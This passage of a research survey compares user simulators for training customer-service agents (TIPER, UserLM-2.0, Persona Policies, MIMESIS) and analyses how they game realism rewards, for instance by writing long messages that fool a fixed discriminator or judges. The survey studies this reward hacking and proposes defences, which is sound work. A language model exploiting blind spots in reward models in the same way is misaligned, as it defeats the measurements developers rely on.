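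The search approximates this objective. In each of 15 rounds, GPT-5.5 reads conversations with the current persona and rewrites part of the persona. A smaller model rejects the new persona if it is unnatural, is tied to one task, or instructs the customer to withhold facts when asked directly. A persona that passes must then lower the agent's score on about ten tasks. If it does, the simulated customer uses it in two conversations with the agent on each of 20 to 30 other tasks, and two judges check the conversations that failed.

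The gate rejects the persona if more than 5% of the failures contain a task-critical error by the simulated user, so with fewer than 20 failures, a single error is enough. The search keeps up to three personas that are hardest on different tasks, then picks the one with the lowest average score. The reported results come from a third set of tasks that the search never uses.

These rules have two ways of dealing with the customer who never gives her order number. The text check rejects an instruction never to reveal an account number. The search also excludes conversations that reach the limit of 100 steps, so there is nothing to gain by stalling until the limit.

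In one retail task, a customer wants to change the address on a laptop order, exchange the laptop for another model and exchange a watch. The default simulated user mentions everything early, and the agent completes all three changes. TIPER's simulated user makes one small request at a time, but still supplies every detail before the agent acts. The agent wrongly concludes that the store's policy doesn't allow both changes to the laptop order, and never exchanges the laptop.

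With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the selected personas lowered the average score in all 12 settings, by 5.8 to 33.7 percentage points, with a median drop of 16.1 points. The largest drops were in math, telecom support and food delivery. The evidence is weaker in the settings closest to the returns desk. In retail, the score fell from 78.4% to 71.6%, but the 95% confidence interval ranges from a 5.6-point gain to a 19.8-point loss. The intervals for banking and airlines also include zero. Xie and colleagues repeated the search for seven agents in four domains, and the score fell in all 28 cases, although by only 0.8 points for one agent in math.

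Few of these failures came from errors by the simulated user. In eight comparisons with other simulated users, task-critical errors appeared in at most 2.5% of TIPER's failed conversations, compared with up to 21.4% for the hand-written difficult users. Two people, without seeing the automatic check's verdicts, also reviewed 150 failures that it had accepted, and a third settled disagreements. They found the task intact in 148 and identified a mistake by the agent in 143.

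Keeping the task intact doesn't make the simulated user's behavior plausible, though. In a programming task, the agent asks which temperature units to use and whether the user has specific cutoffs for words like "cold". The user has exact cutoffs but answers only the question about units and asks for "a simple phrase". The agent makes up its own cutoffs and fails. TIPER's rules allow this because the user would have given the cutoffs if the agent had asked again. But someone who cared about the exact cutoffs would probably have mentioned them the first time.

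Removing either the integrity gate or the text check made the personas less effective. On telecom tasks, TIPER lowered GPT-5.4's score by 25.3 points with both checks, but by only 10.5 without the gate and 4.3 without the text check. Xie and colleagues suggest that the checks steer the search away from shortcuts that don't work on new tasks. The scoring may also contribute, because a search without the gate can find failures in invalid conversations, which the final test excludes. The result therefore shows that the checks help find valid failures, but not that they make simulated users more difficult in general.

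### How much TIPER's gain in realism shows

Although TIPER doesn't reward realism, its users scored higher than the default ones on the User-Sim Index (USI), which compares simulated users with people. The table also shows how much GPT-5.4's average score changed relative to the default user.

| User | USI, airline | USI, retail | Change in score, airline | Change in score, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
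| People | 90.7 | 92.5 | | |
| Default | 67.5 | 72.0 | 0 | 0 |
| TIPER | 73.1 | 74.3 | −10.0 | −6.8 |
| Emotional | 60.2 | 66.6 | −9.0 | 0 |
| Tangential | 60.3 | 62.2 | −2.0 | +6.2 |
| Fragmented messages | 72.0 | 79.6 | −1.3 | +4.9 |
| Unavailable services | 60.3 | 66.5 | −5.3 | +4.3 |

TIPER closed about a quarter of the gap between the default simulated user and real people on airline tasks, and about a tenth on retail tasks. Improving on the default user is easy because it is so unlike people. Many personas that make it terser or less forthcoming will bring it closer to them, whether or not they were optimized to cause failures.

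Realism and difficulty don't always rise together. On retail tasks, the hand-written user with fragmented messages scored 5.3 USI points higher than TIPER, but GPT-5.4 did better with it than with the default user. The emotional user made airline tasks almost as hard as TIPER did, but was less realistic than the default user.

Xie and colleagues also adapted the persona search from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, which had made simulated users more realistic, by replacing its reward for human likeness with one for difficulty. With the new reward, the search made users less realistic. Their USI was 69.4 on airline tasks but only 62.1 on retail tasks, almost ten points below the default.

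TIPER's search also included some constraints for realism. TIPER instructs GPT-5.5 to produce a realistic customer, rejects unnatural personas with a text check, and prompts the simulator to use "a natural human interaction style". The gain is best read as the result of making a very soft user more difficult under these constraints. It gives little reason to expect that increasing the difficulty further would make the user even more humanlike.

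TIPER also uses the same final persona for every customer in a domain. A test of a store with the retail persona would include only customers who reveal one small request at a time, so the failure rate wouldn't apply to the store as a whole.

### Letting another model adjust the users

In *EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent, usually Claude Code, supervises training and adjusts the balance between realism and difficulty as it runs. It reads the conversations and training statistics, and can then edit the simulated user's instructions, the rewards and the training settings. It also keeps notes for later runs. The simulated user follows hand-editable rules with probability ε and otherwise uses a language model. The coding agent can change ε too.

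The aim is to give the agent more to learn from, which may mean making simulated users more difficult, more consistent or less likely to reveal answers early. On ColBench, a programming benchmark in which the agent must ask about requirements, the method raised a small model's success rate to 60.0%, compared with 43.9% for the best earlier method. The rule-based user contributed little without the supervisor's other changes. The agent solved 21.3% of the tasks with an even mix of rule-based and language-model users and 20.0% with the language-model user alone, a difference well within the variation between evaluations.

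Cai and colleagues don't measure how the supervisor's changes affect the users' realism. The supervisor's input includes the agent's training progress, which favors keeping any change that helps training, even one that makes the user more regular than a person would be. A developer could add a realism score to that input, but would then have to specify how much realism to give up for faster learning.

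## How realism scores are gamed

A simulator games a realism score when training raises the score without making the simulated users more like people. Developers can't detect this from the score alone, because it also rises when the users do become more realistic. They have to compare it with a second measure that wasn't used in training. If the score rises while the second measure stays level or falls, the simulator is probably gaming the score, though the second measure could also be flawed.

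Gaming can take at least four forms. Some have documented examples, and others follow only from how the scores work.

| Form | At the returns desk | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a classifier's blind spot | Customers write messages of whatever length the classifier happens to accept | Documented in tests for UserLM-2.0 |
| Imitating surface marks | A customer types in lowercase with typos but still lists every fact in perfect order | Partly documented: a search produced such instructions, but their effect on the score is an inference |
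| Collapsing onto one safe kind of user | Every customer sends two messages of similar length, whatever she wants | Documented for message length and number of messages, inferred for personality |
| Behaving well in some messages and applying pressure in others | A customer chats naturally for nine messages and makes the return impossible in the tenth | Inferred |

Persona Policies searches for instructions that make simulated users more human, and *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* reports that some of the instructions it found tell the user to "use lowercase and shorthand". None of the 19 features in its classifier measures capital letters or spelling, so lowercase can't raise the score directly, but shorthand can because it shortens the messages. The lowercase may have come from the language model that critiques the conversations, whose prompt gives a lack of typos as an example of unrealistic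 behavior. Many people do type this way, so these surface habits are a problem only if they replace more important changes.

A score that averages over messages is the easiest to game by behaving well in most of them. Suppose a judge rates each of ten messages from 0 to 1, and the developer requires an average of 0.8. Nine messages at 0.95 and one at 0 average 0.86, so the customer passes even if the one bad message makes the return impossible. Adding up log-odds, as DIAL does, gives a single implausible message more weight. But if the discriminator is imperfect, nine messages that each gain 0.35 for seeming especially human can still cancel a penalty of 3 on the tenth.

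### Five naturalness rewards compared

*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* also tests versions of UserLM-2.0 trained with a different naturalness reward, or none, in place of the retrained discriminator. The first three columns of numbers are average scores out of 100 from the detectors used in testing, and the last two are percentages of conversations.

| Naturalness reward | Detector trained on this simulator | Detector trained on all simulators | Pangram | Passed at least one detector | Valid |
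|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed discriminator | 0.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Judge that rates from 1 to 5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 13.1 | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| Judge that picks the real conversation from a pair | 1.0 | 4.9 | 23.1 | 24.5 | 7.0 |
| None | 6.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 | 42.0 | 20.7 |
| Retrained discriminator (UserLM-2.0) | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 | 71.8 | 46.2 |
| Fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 68.2 | 27.8 |

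Without a naturalness reward, reinforcement learning cut the pass rate from 68.2% to 42.0%. The fixed discriminator and the two judges were supposed to prevent this drop, but they lowered the pass rate by another 18 to 31 points. A poor realism reward can therefore make simulated users less realistic than having no realism reward at all.

The scores for staying on task did not identify the least natural simulators. Those three covered 89% to 93% of their goals, and at least 95% of their conversations passed the quality check. UserLM-2.0 scored slightly lower on both, at 88% and 90%. The developers report only one trained model for each reward, so the difference between the two judges could be chance, but the gap between them and the retrained discriminator is probably too large to be.

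### How message length beat the fixed discriminator

In the developers' first experiments, the simulator earned the maximum naturalness reward from a fixed discriminator within 75 training steps by writing fewer but much longer messages. When the developers later read conversations from the version in the table, they found that it had settled on a narrow range of word counts and message counts that reliably fooled the discriminator.

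An ideal discriminator outputs p/(p + q), which suggests why this was possible. Here p is how often a behavior occurs among real users, and q is how often it occurred in the fine-tuned model's conversations before reinforcement learning. If real users sometimes send two very long messages and that model almost never did, the output for such conversations is close to 1. Because the discriminator is fixed, the output stays there even if the simulator later produces only conversations like these.

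If neither people nor the fine-tuned model ever wrote such conversations, p and q are both zero and the formula is undefined. These conversations add nothing to the training loss, so the network's output for them depends on how it happens to extrapolate. The space of possible conversations is large, so some of these outputs will be above 0.5, and reinforcement learning is good at finding them. The reward for covering the goal probably helped it find this one, since a longer message has room for more of the goal.

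Retraining the discriminator removes a blind spot only after the simulator has started to use it. The developers scored conversations from each stage of UserLM-2.0's training with the discriminators from every other stage. Later discriminators classified most of the earlier conversations as simulated, while earlier discriminators classified most of the later ones as real. The simulator therefore learned to fool each new discriminator and continued to fool the old ones. A high score from the current discriminator is weak evidence of realism, because the simulator has had up to 25 steps to learn its weaknesses. A fair test requires a discriminator trained on the finished simulator's conversations.

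### Why judges failed here and helped Turing-RL

When simulators were trained with the judges' rewards, their messages grew to an average of as many as 400 words. Real users in the same tests needed 34 words for each part of their goal, so a 400-word message had room for about a dozen parts. A judge that reads only one conversation might accept a message of that length, because some people paste long texts into chatbots. But it can't detect that the simulator writes messages this long all the time.

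The developers conclude that judges are not effective for evaluating naturalness, and they cite Turing-RL's method as an example of a kind of reward they found harmful. But *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* reports that training with a judge's reward made simulated users more convincing, and on chats, human judges also found them more convincing. The two experiments differ in many ways.

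| | Judges in the tests for UserLM-2.0 | Judge in Turing-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-9B, without reasoning | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
| What it judges | All the user's messages in a conversation | One message, given the conversation so far |
| Information about the user | The goal | The user's earlier conversations |
| Guidance | Three examples | Written criteria and penalties |
| Protection against gaming | None specific to the judge | A cap on the reward and a penalty for unusual length |
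| Other goals in the reward | Covering the goal, ending properly | None |
| Main tests | Trained detectors | Another language model and people |

The judges for UserLM-2.0 were inaccurate from the start. The developers tried ten sets of examples for each judge and kept the best, but the ratings were still off by an average of 1.2 points on a five-point scale, and the pairwise judge identified the real conversation only 71% of the time. At that accuracy, about two of the eight conversations in a GRPO group would pass as real before any training. GRPO then makes the features they share more likely, whether or not those features are humanlike.

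The length penalty is a likely reason for Turing-RL's success. It discourages messages much longer or shorter than the real one, which is the change that ruined the other simulators. Comparison with a real example doesn't explain the success, because one of the failed judges also made such comparisons. The larger judge and the user's history probably helped too, but neither paper tests these differences one at a time.

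Differences between the tests may also explain some of the disagreement. Detectors trained on a simulator's own output are much harder to fool than people are, and Turing-RL's main results don't rule out that it might have scored poorly with such a detector. Its test judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, lost its usual advantage over people on Turing-RL's chat messages. Either those messages had fewer flaws of any kind, or training had mainly removed the flaws listed in its criteria, which Sonnet also used.

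### What UserLM-2.0's pass rate hides

The developers write that reinforcement learning made UserLM-2.0 better at the task without making it less natural. The pass rate and Pangram results support this, but its average score fell from 25.3 to 9.4 on the strictest detector and from 50.7 to 36.1 on the general one. On the strictest detector, UserLM-2.0 also scored below two older fine-tuned simulators, SFTUser-14B (10.7) and UserLM-8B (12.7).

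The pass rate counts only each conversation's best score across the three detectors. If conversations had to score at least 0.5 on all three, UserLM-2.0's pass rate would be at most 19%. This limit follows from its average score of 0.094 on the strictest detector, because if a share k of conversations score at least 0.5, the average must be at least 0.5k. The same limit for the model before reinforcement learning is 51%.

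The version trained without rewards for coverage and proper endings is a more extreme case. It had the highest pass rate of any simulator tested, 81.2%, but averaged only 2.7 on the strictest detector. At most 5% of its conversations could have passed that detector, so nearly all its passes came from the other two, mainly Pangram, where it averaged 78.8.

The results for simple and complicated goals show where UserLM-2.0 improved. In each cell, the first number is for the model before reinforcement learning and the second is for UserLM-2.0.

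| Parts in the goal | Strictest detector | Pangram | Passed at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 → 23 | 91 → 89 | 96% → 95% |
| 3 | 28 → 10 | 56 → 61 | 74% → 79% |
| 5 | 16 → 3 | 37 → 49 | 58% → 64% |
| 7 | 10 → 5 | 20 → 45 | 38% → 53% |

The strictest score fell for every kind of goal. The pass rate rose only for goals with three or more parts, and Pangram's score rose most for the most complicated ones. However, the developers gave Pangram only the user's messages up to and including the one that brought the total above 100 words, so it scored just the beginning of long conversations. UserLM-2.0 typically uses 59 words per part of a goal, so a conversation about a seven-part goal can run to about 400 words, and Pangram may score less than half of it. A simulator rewarded for difficulty could pass this test with a natural opening and then become impossible to serve.

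Pangram's developers also trained it to recognize text written by AI assistants, not by simulated users. A simulator can lose its assistant style and still differ from the people in WildChat.

The strictest detector can be too harsh, though. It specializes in one simulator, so a harmless habit, such as opening every conversation with the same phrase, is enough for a low score. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's output more uniform, which makes such habits easier to find. A drop from 25.3 to 9.4 means that the simulated users became easier to recognize, not that they became less than half as useful for training an agent.

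### A perfect score from the wrong threshold

On WildChat, Persona Policies has a similar gap between human-likeness, which guided the search, and the behavioral scores, which did not.

| WildChat | Default simulator | Evolved personas | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, from 0 to 1 | 0.073 | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| Communication style | 33.6 | 62.8 | 81.2 |
| Information disclosure | 62.9 | 56.4 | 92.9 |
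| Clarification | 36.7 | 35.2 | 86.0 |
| Error reaction | 15.9 | 44.2 | 65.5 |
| Average of the four behavioral scores | 37.3 | 49.7 | 81.4 |

Both measures use the same 19 features, so the classifier had enough information to detect the difference. It probably failed to because a decision tree splits conversations at thresholds, and those thresholds only have to separate people from the default simulator. In the customer-service tasks, people wrote 9.2 words per message and the default simulator wrote 54.6, so a threshold anywhere between the two separates them well. Personas that write 3 and 25 words per message could both fall on the human side, although neither is typical of people.

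The classifier also depends heavily on message length. In one version for the retail tasks, the share of very short messages, the average number of words and the variation in length together accounted for 66% of the total feature importance. The only clarification feature among the ten most important was expressed uncertainty, at 1.7%. If the WildChat classifier weights features similarly, a search can reach a human-likeness score of 0.99 by roughly matching human message lengths, and would gain little by improving how simulated users ask for clarification.

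A classifier can be gamed even if it was highly accurate before the search. That accuracy applies only to the kinds of conversations it was trained to classify, and the search is designed to find new kinds. The same retail classifier correctly distinguished people from the default simulator in 98.8% of new conversations before the search. The search then raised the average human-likeness of simulated users from 0.11 to 0.66. This could be a real improvement, since the behavioral match also rose from 50.8 to 68.3, but the 98.8% accuracy isn't evidence that it is.

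### Defenses

Retraining the discriminator has the best evidence. With the same competing rewards, it raised the pass rate from 11.3% to 71.8% and improved results on all three detectors. The remaining weakness is the delay between retrainings. Retraining more often would shorten the delay but give each discriminator fewer new conversations to learn from. On the strictest detector, UserLM-2.0 also scored only 2.8 points higher than the version without a naturalness reward.

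Combining detectors helps if they have different weaknesses, but how much it helps depends heavily on the rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose each of three detectors wrongly accepts 30% of simulated conversations and correctly accepts 90% of real ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Simulated conversations accepted | Real conversations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if any detector accepts | 66% | 99.9% |
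| Accept if at least two accept | 22% | 97% |
| Accept if all three accept | 3% | 73% |

UserLM-2.0's tests use the most lenient rule. Requiring two of three would remove most of the false passes in this example and reject few real users. The benefit would be smaller in practice because the detectors' errors aren't independent, particularly when the detectors share an architecture and the same real conversations. UserLM-2.0 suggests combining discriminators that read different things, such as single messages and whole conversations, or the user's side with and without the assistant's replies. Its own training used one discriminator at a time.

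Coverage terms, such as the one in Persona Policies, protect against personas collapsing onto one kind of user or drifting away from human behavior. On WildChat, the evolved personas scored 0.53 on coverage and people scored 0.70, a shortfall that the human-likeness score did not reveal. But coverage relies on the same 19 features as the classifier, so neither can detect a fault that those features miss.

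An experiment in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* shows how much the features matter. It replaced them with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The embeddings separated real people from every simulator so sharply that the coverage score no longer distinguished better personas from worse ones, so the researchers kept only the part of the score that measures the distance from each real user to the nearest persona. This made the search workable but removed the part that penalizes personas unlike any real person.

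The most direct way to discover gaming is to test the simulator with a held-out detector, one the developer never uses in training. The detector stays independent only if it doesn't influence the choice of simulator. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of six equally realistic versions, random error alone raises that score by about 1.3 standard deviations on average. UserLM-2.0's developers chose among saved versions partly by how closely message lengths and message counts matched those of real users, so a close match on those measures isn't independent evidence of realism. A held-out detector should also use different criteria from the reward. Turing-RL's test judge used the same criteria.

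Caps and penalties for known tricks are easy to add, and Turing-RL uses both, but they don't stop tricks the developer hasn't noticed. A length penalty would have stopped the 400-word messages, but the simulator might then have exploited another weakness in the judge.

### Adding a reward for difficulty

All these simulators gamed their scores even though none was rewarded for making an agent fail. Adding that reward should make gaming more attractive. Suppose a discriminator gives 1 to any customer it accepts and 0 to any other, and it wrongly accepts a customer who never gives her order number. With no other reward, the simulator gets 1 for playing either her or a realistic cooperative customer, so the reward doesn't favor her. If the simulator also gets 1 each time the agent fails, it averages 2.0 for playing her, compared with 1.1 for a cooperative customer, 1.4 for a terse one and 1.9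 for a hostile one, so exploiting the discriminator's error becomes its best strategy.

Retraining can correct this if the reward for difficulty isn't too large. Once the discriminator rejects the impossible customer, she earns 1.0, less than any customer it accepts. But if each failure is worth 2, she still earns 2.0 when rejected, more than the 1.8 earned by a terse customer it accepts or a hostile one it rejects because she has become too common. A better discriminator doesn't help in this case. The developer has to lower the weight on difficulty or make the penalty increase with how unrealistic the behavior is.

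In the comparison of rewards for UserLM-2.0, rewards for covering goals and ending conversations lowered the pass rate by 26 points when nothing rewarded naturalness. Those rewards don't directly oppose realism, since real users do both. A reward for the agent's failures favors behavior that is uncommon among real users, so it could lower the pass rate further.

None of the three papers measured whether rewarding difficulty leads a simulator to game its realism score, because none of them rewarded a simulator for making an agent fail. Xie and colleagues came closer with their version of the Persona Policies search, but they replaced the reward for human-likeness with one for difficulty, so their result doesn't show how well a realism reward works alongside a difficulty reward. To find out, a developer could train several simulators with the same realism reward and increasing weights on difficulty,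 then train a new discriminator on each one's conversations. If the realism score from training stayed high while the new discriminators identified the simulated users more and more accurately as the weight increased, the difficulty reward would be causing the simulators to game their realism scores.

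## Testing realism against people

A detector that wasn't used to train a simulator is a better check on its realism than the training score, but it can miss kinds of simulator it hasn't seen. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on conversations between shoppers and a program that recommends clothes. One detector had learned to tell real shoppers from those played by a prompted model, and it made no mistakes on new conversations of the same two kinds. But it classified 96% of conversations by a simulator fine-tuned on real shoppers as human. A detector trained on that simulator's conversations correctly identified all of them as simulated.

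A simulator can therefore pass a detector by differing from the simulators the detector was trained on. Comparing simulated users with people avoids this problem, as long as the comparison uses something the simulator was never rewarded for. Otherwise, the simulator may already have learned to produce conversations that the comparison wrongly rates as realistic. The least demanding test is to ask people to spot the simulated users, and the most demanding is to train an agent with them and measure how well it does with real users.

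### Whether people can spot simulated users

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, which introduced Persona Policies, includes a blind test of this kind. Annotators read transcripts of retail conversations and decided whether the customer was a person or a bot, or said they weren't sure. The same model played the agent throughout. The researchers recruited 20 annotators and excluded four who didn't finish or failed to recognize a deliberately obvious bot. The remaining 16 judged 87 conversations.

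| Customer | Judged human |
|---|---|
| Real person | 80.0% |
| Evolved persona | 80.4% |
| Default simulator | 46.5% |

The result for the default simulator shows that annotators could often tell when a customer was artificial. The percentages make the match between personas and people look more certain than it is. If the 87 conversations were split evenly, there were only about 29 of each kind, so the comparison could easily miss a true difference of ten points.

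*PersonaForge* (2026) reports a similar study of another simulator, with 16 transcripts each from real users, the full simulator and two altered versions of it. The researchers made the transcripts similar in length and formatting across all four groups. Annotators judged 75% of the real users and 72% of the full simulator's users to be human, and their overall accuracy was 51.6%, close to chance. These percentages are consistent with 32 judgments for each of those two groups, which would give the accuracy a margin of error of about 12 points.

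The altered versions scored 66% and 62%, which *PersonaForge* presents as evidence for the full version's design. But the difference between 75% and 62% is only four judgments out of 32. No group was easy to recognize, and the annotators agreed no more than chance would predict. The study therefore doesn't show that they would have noticed a poor simulator.

Annotators, like a judge that reads single conversations, can't tell how common a kind of customer is. This matters because one of the evolved programs in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* instructs the model that writes the personas to "Aim for EXTREME CONTRASTS" and avoid average users.

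A reader of the transcript also can't check whether the customer kept to the task. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants to exchange a jacket for a red one with a half zipper. In one persona, he is an irritated retired teacher, instructed to "forget" the half zipper at first and to misspell his email address. The classifier gave this persona a human-likeness of 0.975. People do make such mistakes, but an agent can't find an account under a misspelled address. If the customer never mentions the zipper, the agent also can't know which jacket is the right one.

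Readers are also poor judges of what a user feels. Meshi and colleagues asked shoppers after each conversation to report their satisfaction message by message, then had other people estimate it from the transcript. The correlation between the two was only 0.16, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. A language model's estimates correlated about as weakly with the shoppers' reports (0.17), but much more strongly with the other readers' estimates (0.58). People and models associate similar language with satisfaction, but that language has little to do with how satisfied the shoppers were. A blind test therefore measures whether simulated users sound the way readers expect users to sound.

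### Whether the agent fails as often

A simulator can convince readers and still be too easy or too hard for the agent. *MIMESIS* compares the success rate of one fixed agent on τ-bench when different simulators play the customer. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and 82.4% to 84.4% of the time with three of the strongest general-purpose models. With two small pretrained models, its success rate was 14.9 and 16.0 points lower than with real people. With every simulator trained for the role, the rate was within 10.3 points of the human figure.

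But the agent may not have been the same in all of these conversations. *MIMESIS* says it ran on GPT-5.5, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues had already reported the same 63.6% for people who talked with an agent running on GPT-5.2. If *MIMESIS* reused their conversations, some of the 20-point gap comes from a better agent rather than easier customers. The trained simulators that seem well matched to people would then be harder for the newer agent than people are.

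A simulator can also match the overall success rate while making simple returns too hard and complicated ones too easy. *MIMESIS* therefore also reports the outcome-calibration gap from the User-Sim Index, which compares success rates at each level of difficulty.

| Who plays the customer | Average gap to people, in points |
|---|---|
| A separate group of people | 8.1 |
| MIMESIS, larger model | 6.9 |
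| MIMESIS, smaller model | 13.7 |
| Four other trained simulators | 13.5 to 20.2 |
| Three general-purpose models | 18.8 to 20.8 |

By this measure, the larger MIMESIS model is as close to people as another group of people is. The other trained simulators lose much of their advantage. Their average gaps are larger than 10.3 points, so errors on easy and hard tasks must partly cancel out in their overall rates.

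Even if a simulator matched people at every level of difficulty, the match would cover only one agent. Zhu and colleagues evaluated DIAL with a comparison across 14 chatbots, which is a better test of whether a simulator predicts which agent will do better with people.

### Whether users react when the agent changes

An agent changes throughout training, so a simulated user has to stay realistic with later versions as well as the first. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* lists this as a limitation of training with simulators. Logs aren't enough to test whether a simulated user stays realistic, because they only record how people responded to the agents in use at the time.

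To collect data for a direct test, Meshi and colleagues had 897 paid participants shop for clothes in 4,146 conversations. Without telling the participants, they sent about a fifth of the conversations to a deliberately bad recommender, which subtly misread keywords, focused on irrelevant details and searched the catalog with incomplete product descriptions. Shoppers reported more than twice as much frustration with it as with the good recommender, and about 40% less satisfaction.

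The researchers then built two simulators from conversations with the good recommender only. One was a fine-tuned model, and the other was a prompted model given three similar real conversations as examples before each message. A third simulator had only written instructions. All three talked with the bad recommender.

The simulator with only instructions stayed unnaturally polite and patient, as Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe in a shorter account of the work. After switching from the good recommender to the bad one, the other two simulators became more frustrated, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. The simulator with examples also adapted when switching from the bad recommender to the good one.

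These simulators were easy to detect. A detector trained on all of them gave their conversations an average probability of 0.004 of being human, and even a simple classifier that used only words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. Simulated users can therefore be recognizable by their wording and still respond to a bad agent much as people do. Their responses probably matter more than their wording for training, because they determine what the agent learns from its mistakes.

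The test has two weaknesses: it used only one kind of bad recommender, and it relied on a language model to judge how frustrated the simulated users were. When the same model rated real shoppers, it exaggerated how much their frustration differed between the recommenders.

### Pushback at the wrong time

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined a narrower reaction, pushback. Huang took WildChat conversations in which a user had stated a position and the assistant had then clearly challenged or endorsed it. A simulator read each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. A language model then labeled the simulated and real messages separately, counting a message as pushback if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had written, or insisted on the original position.

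| User | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

The first three rows cover about 1,800 conversations, and the Claude models played users in about 200 of them. Real users pushed back more than twice as often when the assistant disagreed with them. GPT-6 Luna pushed back equally often whether or not the assistant disagreed. Most of the other models were closer to people in how much their behavior changed, but all except Haiku pushed back far too often. A developer would have to compare both the overall amount of pushback and how much it changes to catch both Sonnet's excessive pushback and Luna's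 lack of change.

Luna's pushback depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it pushed back 21% of the time if another model judged the assistant's position correct, and 49% if not. Real users pushed back 19% and 24% of the time, respectively. Luna sometimes argued against the view of the user it was playing. In one conversation, a user claimed that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

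An agent trained with such a simulator could learn to reverse its decisions too readily when real customers object. Suppose the returns agent tells customers that they have missed the deadline, and is wrong 25% of the time. If customers push back at Luna's rates, an objection raises the chance that the agent is wrong to 44%. At real users' rates, an objection raises it only to 29%.

The evidence that Luna ignores disagreement is weaker than the evidence that it follows correctness. After a challenge, Luna often wrote something like "I meant", which the labels don't count as pushback. In about half of these messages, Luna seems to have been insisting on its point in different words. Counting that half as pushback would shrink the gap between Luna and real users from 12 points to about five, and counting all such messages would close it. One of two alternative judges also found almost no gap.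 But the link to correctness remained under every definition Huang tried.

Showing Luna real users' replies from similar conversations brought its overall pushback closer to the human rate but did not make it respond to disagreement. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, restored that response. But it still disputed challenges it considered wrong, so it may just have been following the instruction to react to disagreement.

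Neither Huang nor Meshi and colleagues tested a simulator trained to make an agent fail. Such a simulator can earn its reward by staying angry after the agent has fixed the problem, so a developer should test it with both a better and a worse agent and check that the simulated customers complain less to the better one.

### Why a training opponent might have to be realistic

All these tests assume that realism is worth having in a simulator used for training. The usual argument for this has three premises:

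1. An agent learns to do well with the users it meets in training.
2. What it learns helps with real people only as far as the training users resemble them.
3. Rewarding a simulator for the agent's failures makes its users less like people unless something restrains it.

If all three are true, training with an unrestrained opponent prepares the agent for customers it will never have.

There is good evidence that agents adapt to the simulated users they are trained with. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, researchers trained one assistant with a prompted role-player and another with a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat. Language models scored both assistants from 0 to 100. With the role-player as the user, the two scored almost the same, at 88.5 and 88.7. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, the assistant trained with the role-player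 scored 72.9, while the other scored 82.5.

Making a simulator more difficult can bring it closer to people at first if it is too easygoing by default, as happened with TIPER. The claim that hardening reduces realism is therefore more plausible once the simulator is as difficult as people are.

The second premise is the most open to dispute. Roboticists often train robots in simulations whose physics or appearance varies at random, a method called domain randomization. No single simulation has to be accurate, because if they vary widely enough, the robot can handle the real world as one more variation. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* compares training with varied personas to this method. By the same reasoning, an agent that can handle many strange customers might handle ordinary ones too.

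Whether this works depends on what the agent can tell from the conversation. A simulated customer who writes only in verse is unrealistic but probably harmless, since the agent can recognize her and learn to serve her without changing how it treats anyone else. Simulated customers do harm when they look like real ones but need different treatment.

Suppose a customer has ignored the agent's request for her order number. The agent can ask again or hand her over to an employee, who solves half of such cases. If 80% of real customers give the number when asked again, the agent should ask again. But if only 20% of the hardened simulator's customers do, the agent learns to hand customers over, and 50% of real customers' cases are solved instead of 80%. Adding other strange customers to the training wouldn't correct this, because the agent can't learn from them what a real customer would do next.

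The premise is therefore too strong. Training users don't have to resemble people in every way, but in situations that real customers also reach, they should respond to the agent's choices roughly as people do. Varied users can help the agent reach more of those situations. Meshi and Goldman call the degree of realism needed to train a robust agent an open question.

Bao and colleagues' experiments with masked users show that whether artificial variety helps depends on how the agent learns. Random masking differs from how people withhold information because the simulated customer doesn't know that anything is missing. Under plain GRPO, training with it produced no reliable gain, and it lowered the larger model's τ²-bench score by seven to nine points with audible users.

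Masked training did help with the paper's finer method of assigning credit. In this method, the agent keeps a hidden record of what the task needs and what is missing, and training uses the record to compare turns in similar situations. A small model trained this way on masked booking conversations succeeded with 76.8% of masked users, more than any other model of its size in the study. This partly supports the objection, but the test users were also simulated and masked in the same way, so the result doesn't show that the training helped with people.

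*MIMESIS* tested whether training with a more realistic simulator helps with unfamiliar users. It trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with the larger MIMESIS model, then tested both with nine other simulators in eight environments. The second agent did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with the first agent's 26.1. A further method turned the simulator's private thoughts into advice for the agent during training and raised the average to 31.1. The improvement across all nine simulators is encouraging, but none of the test users was a person. The two training simulators differed in difficulty and variety as well as realism.

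### Agents tested with people

Two studies tested trained agents with people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, 283 participants worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued from it. The assistants differed only in the simulator used to train them.

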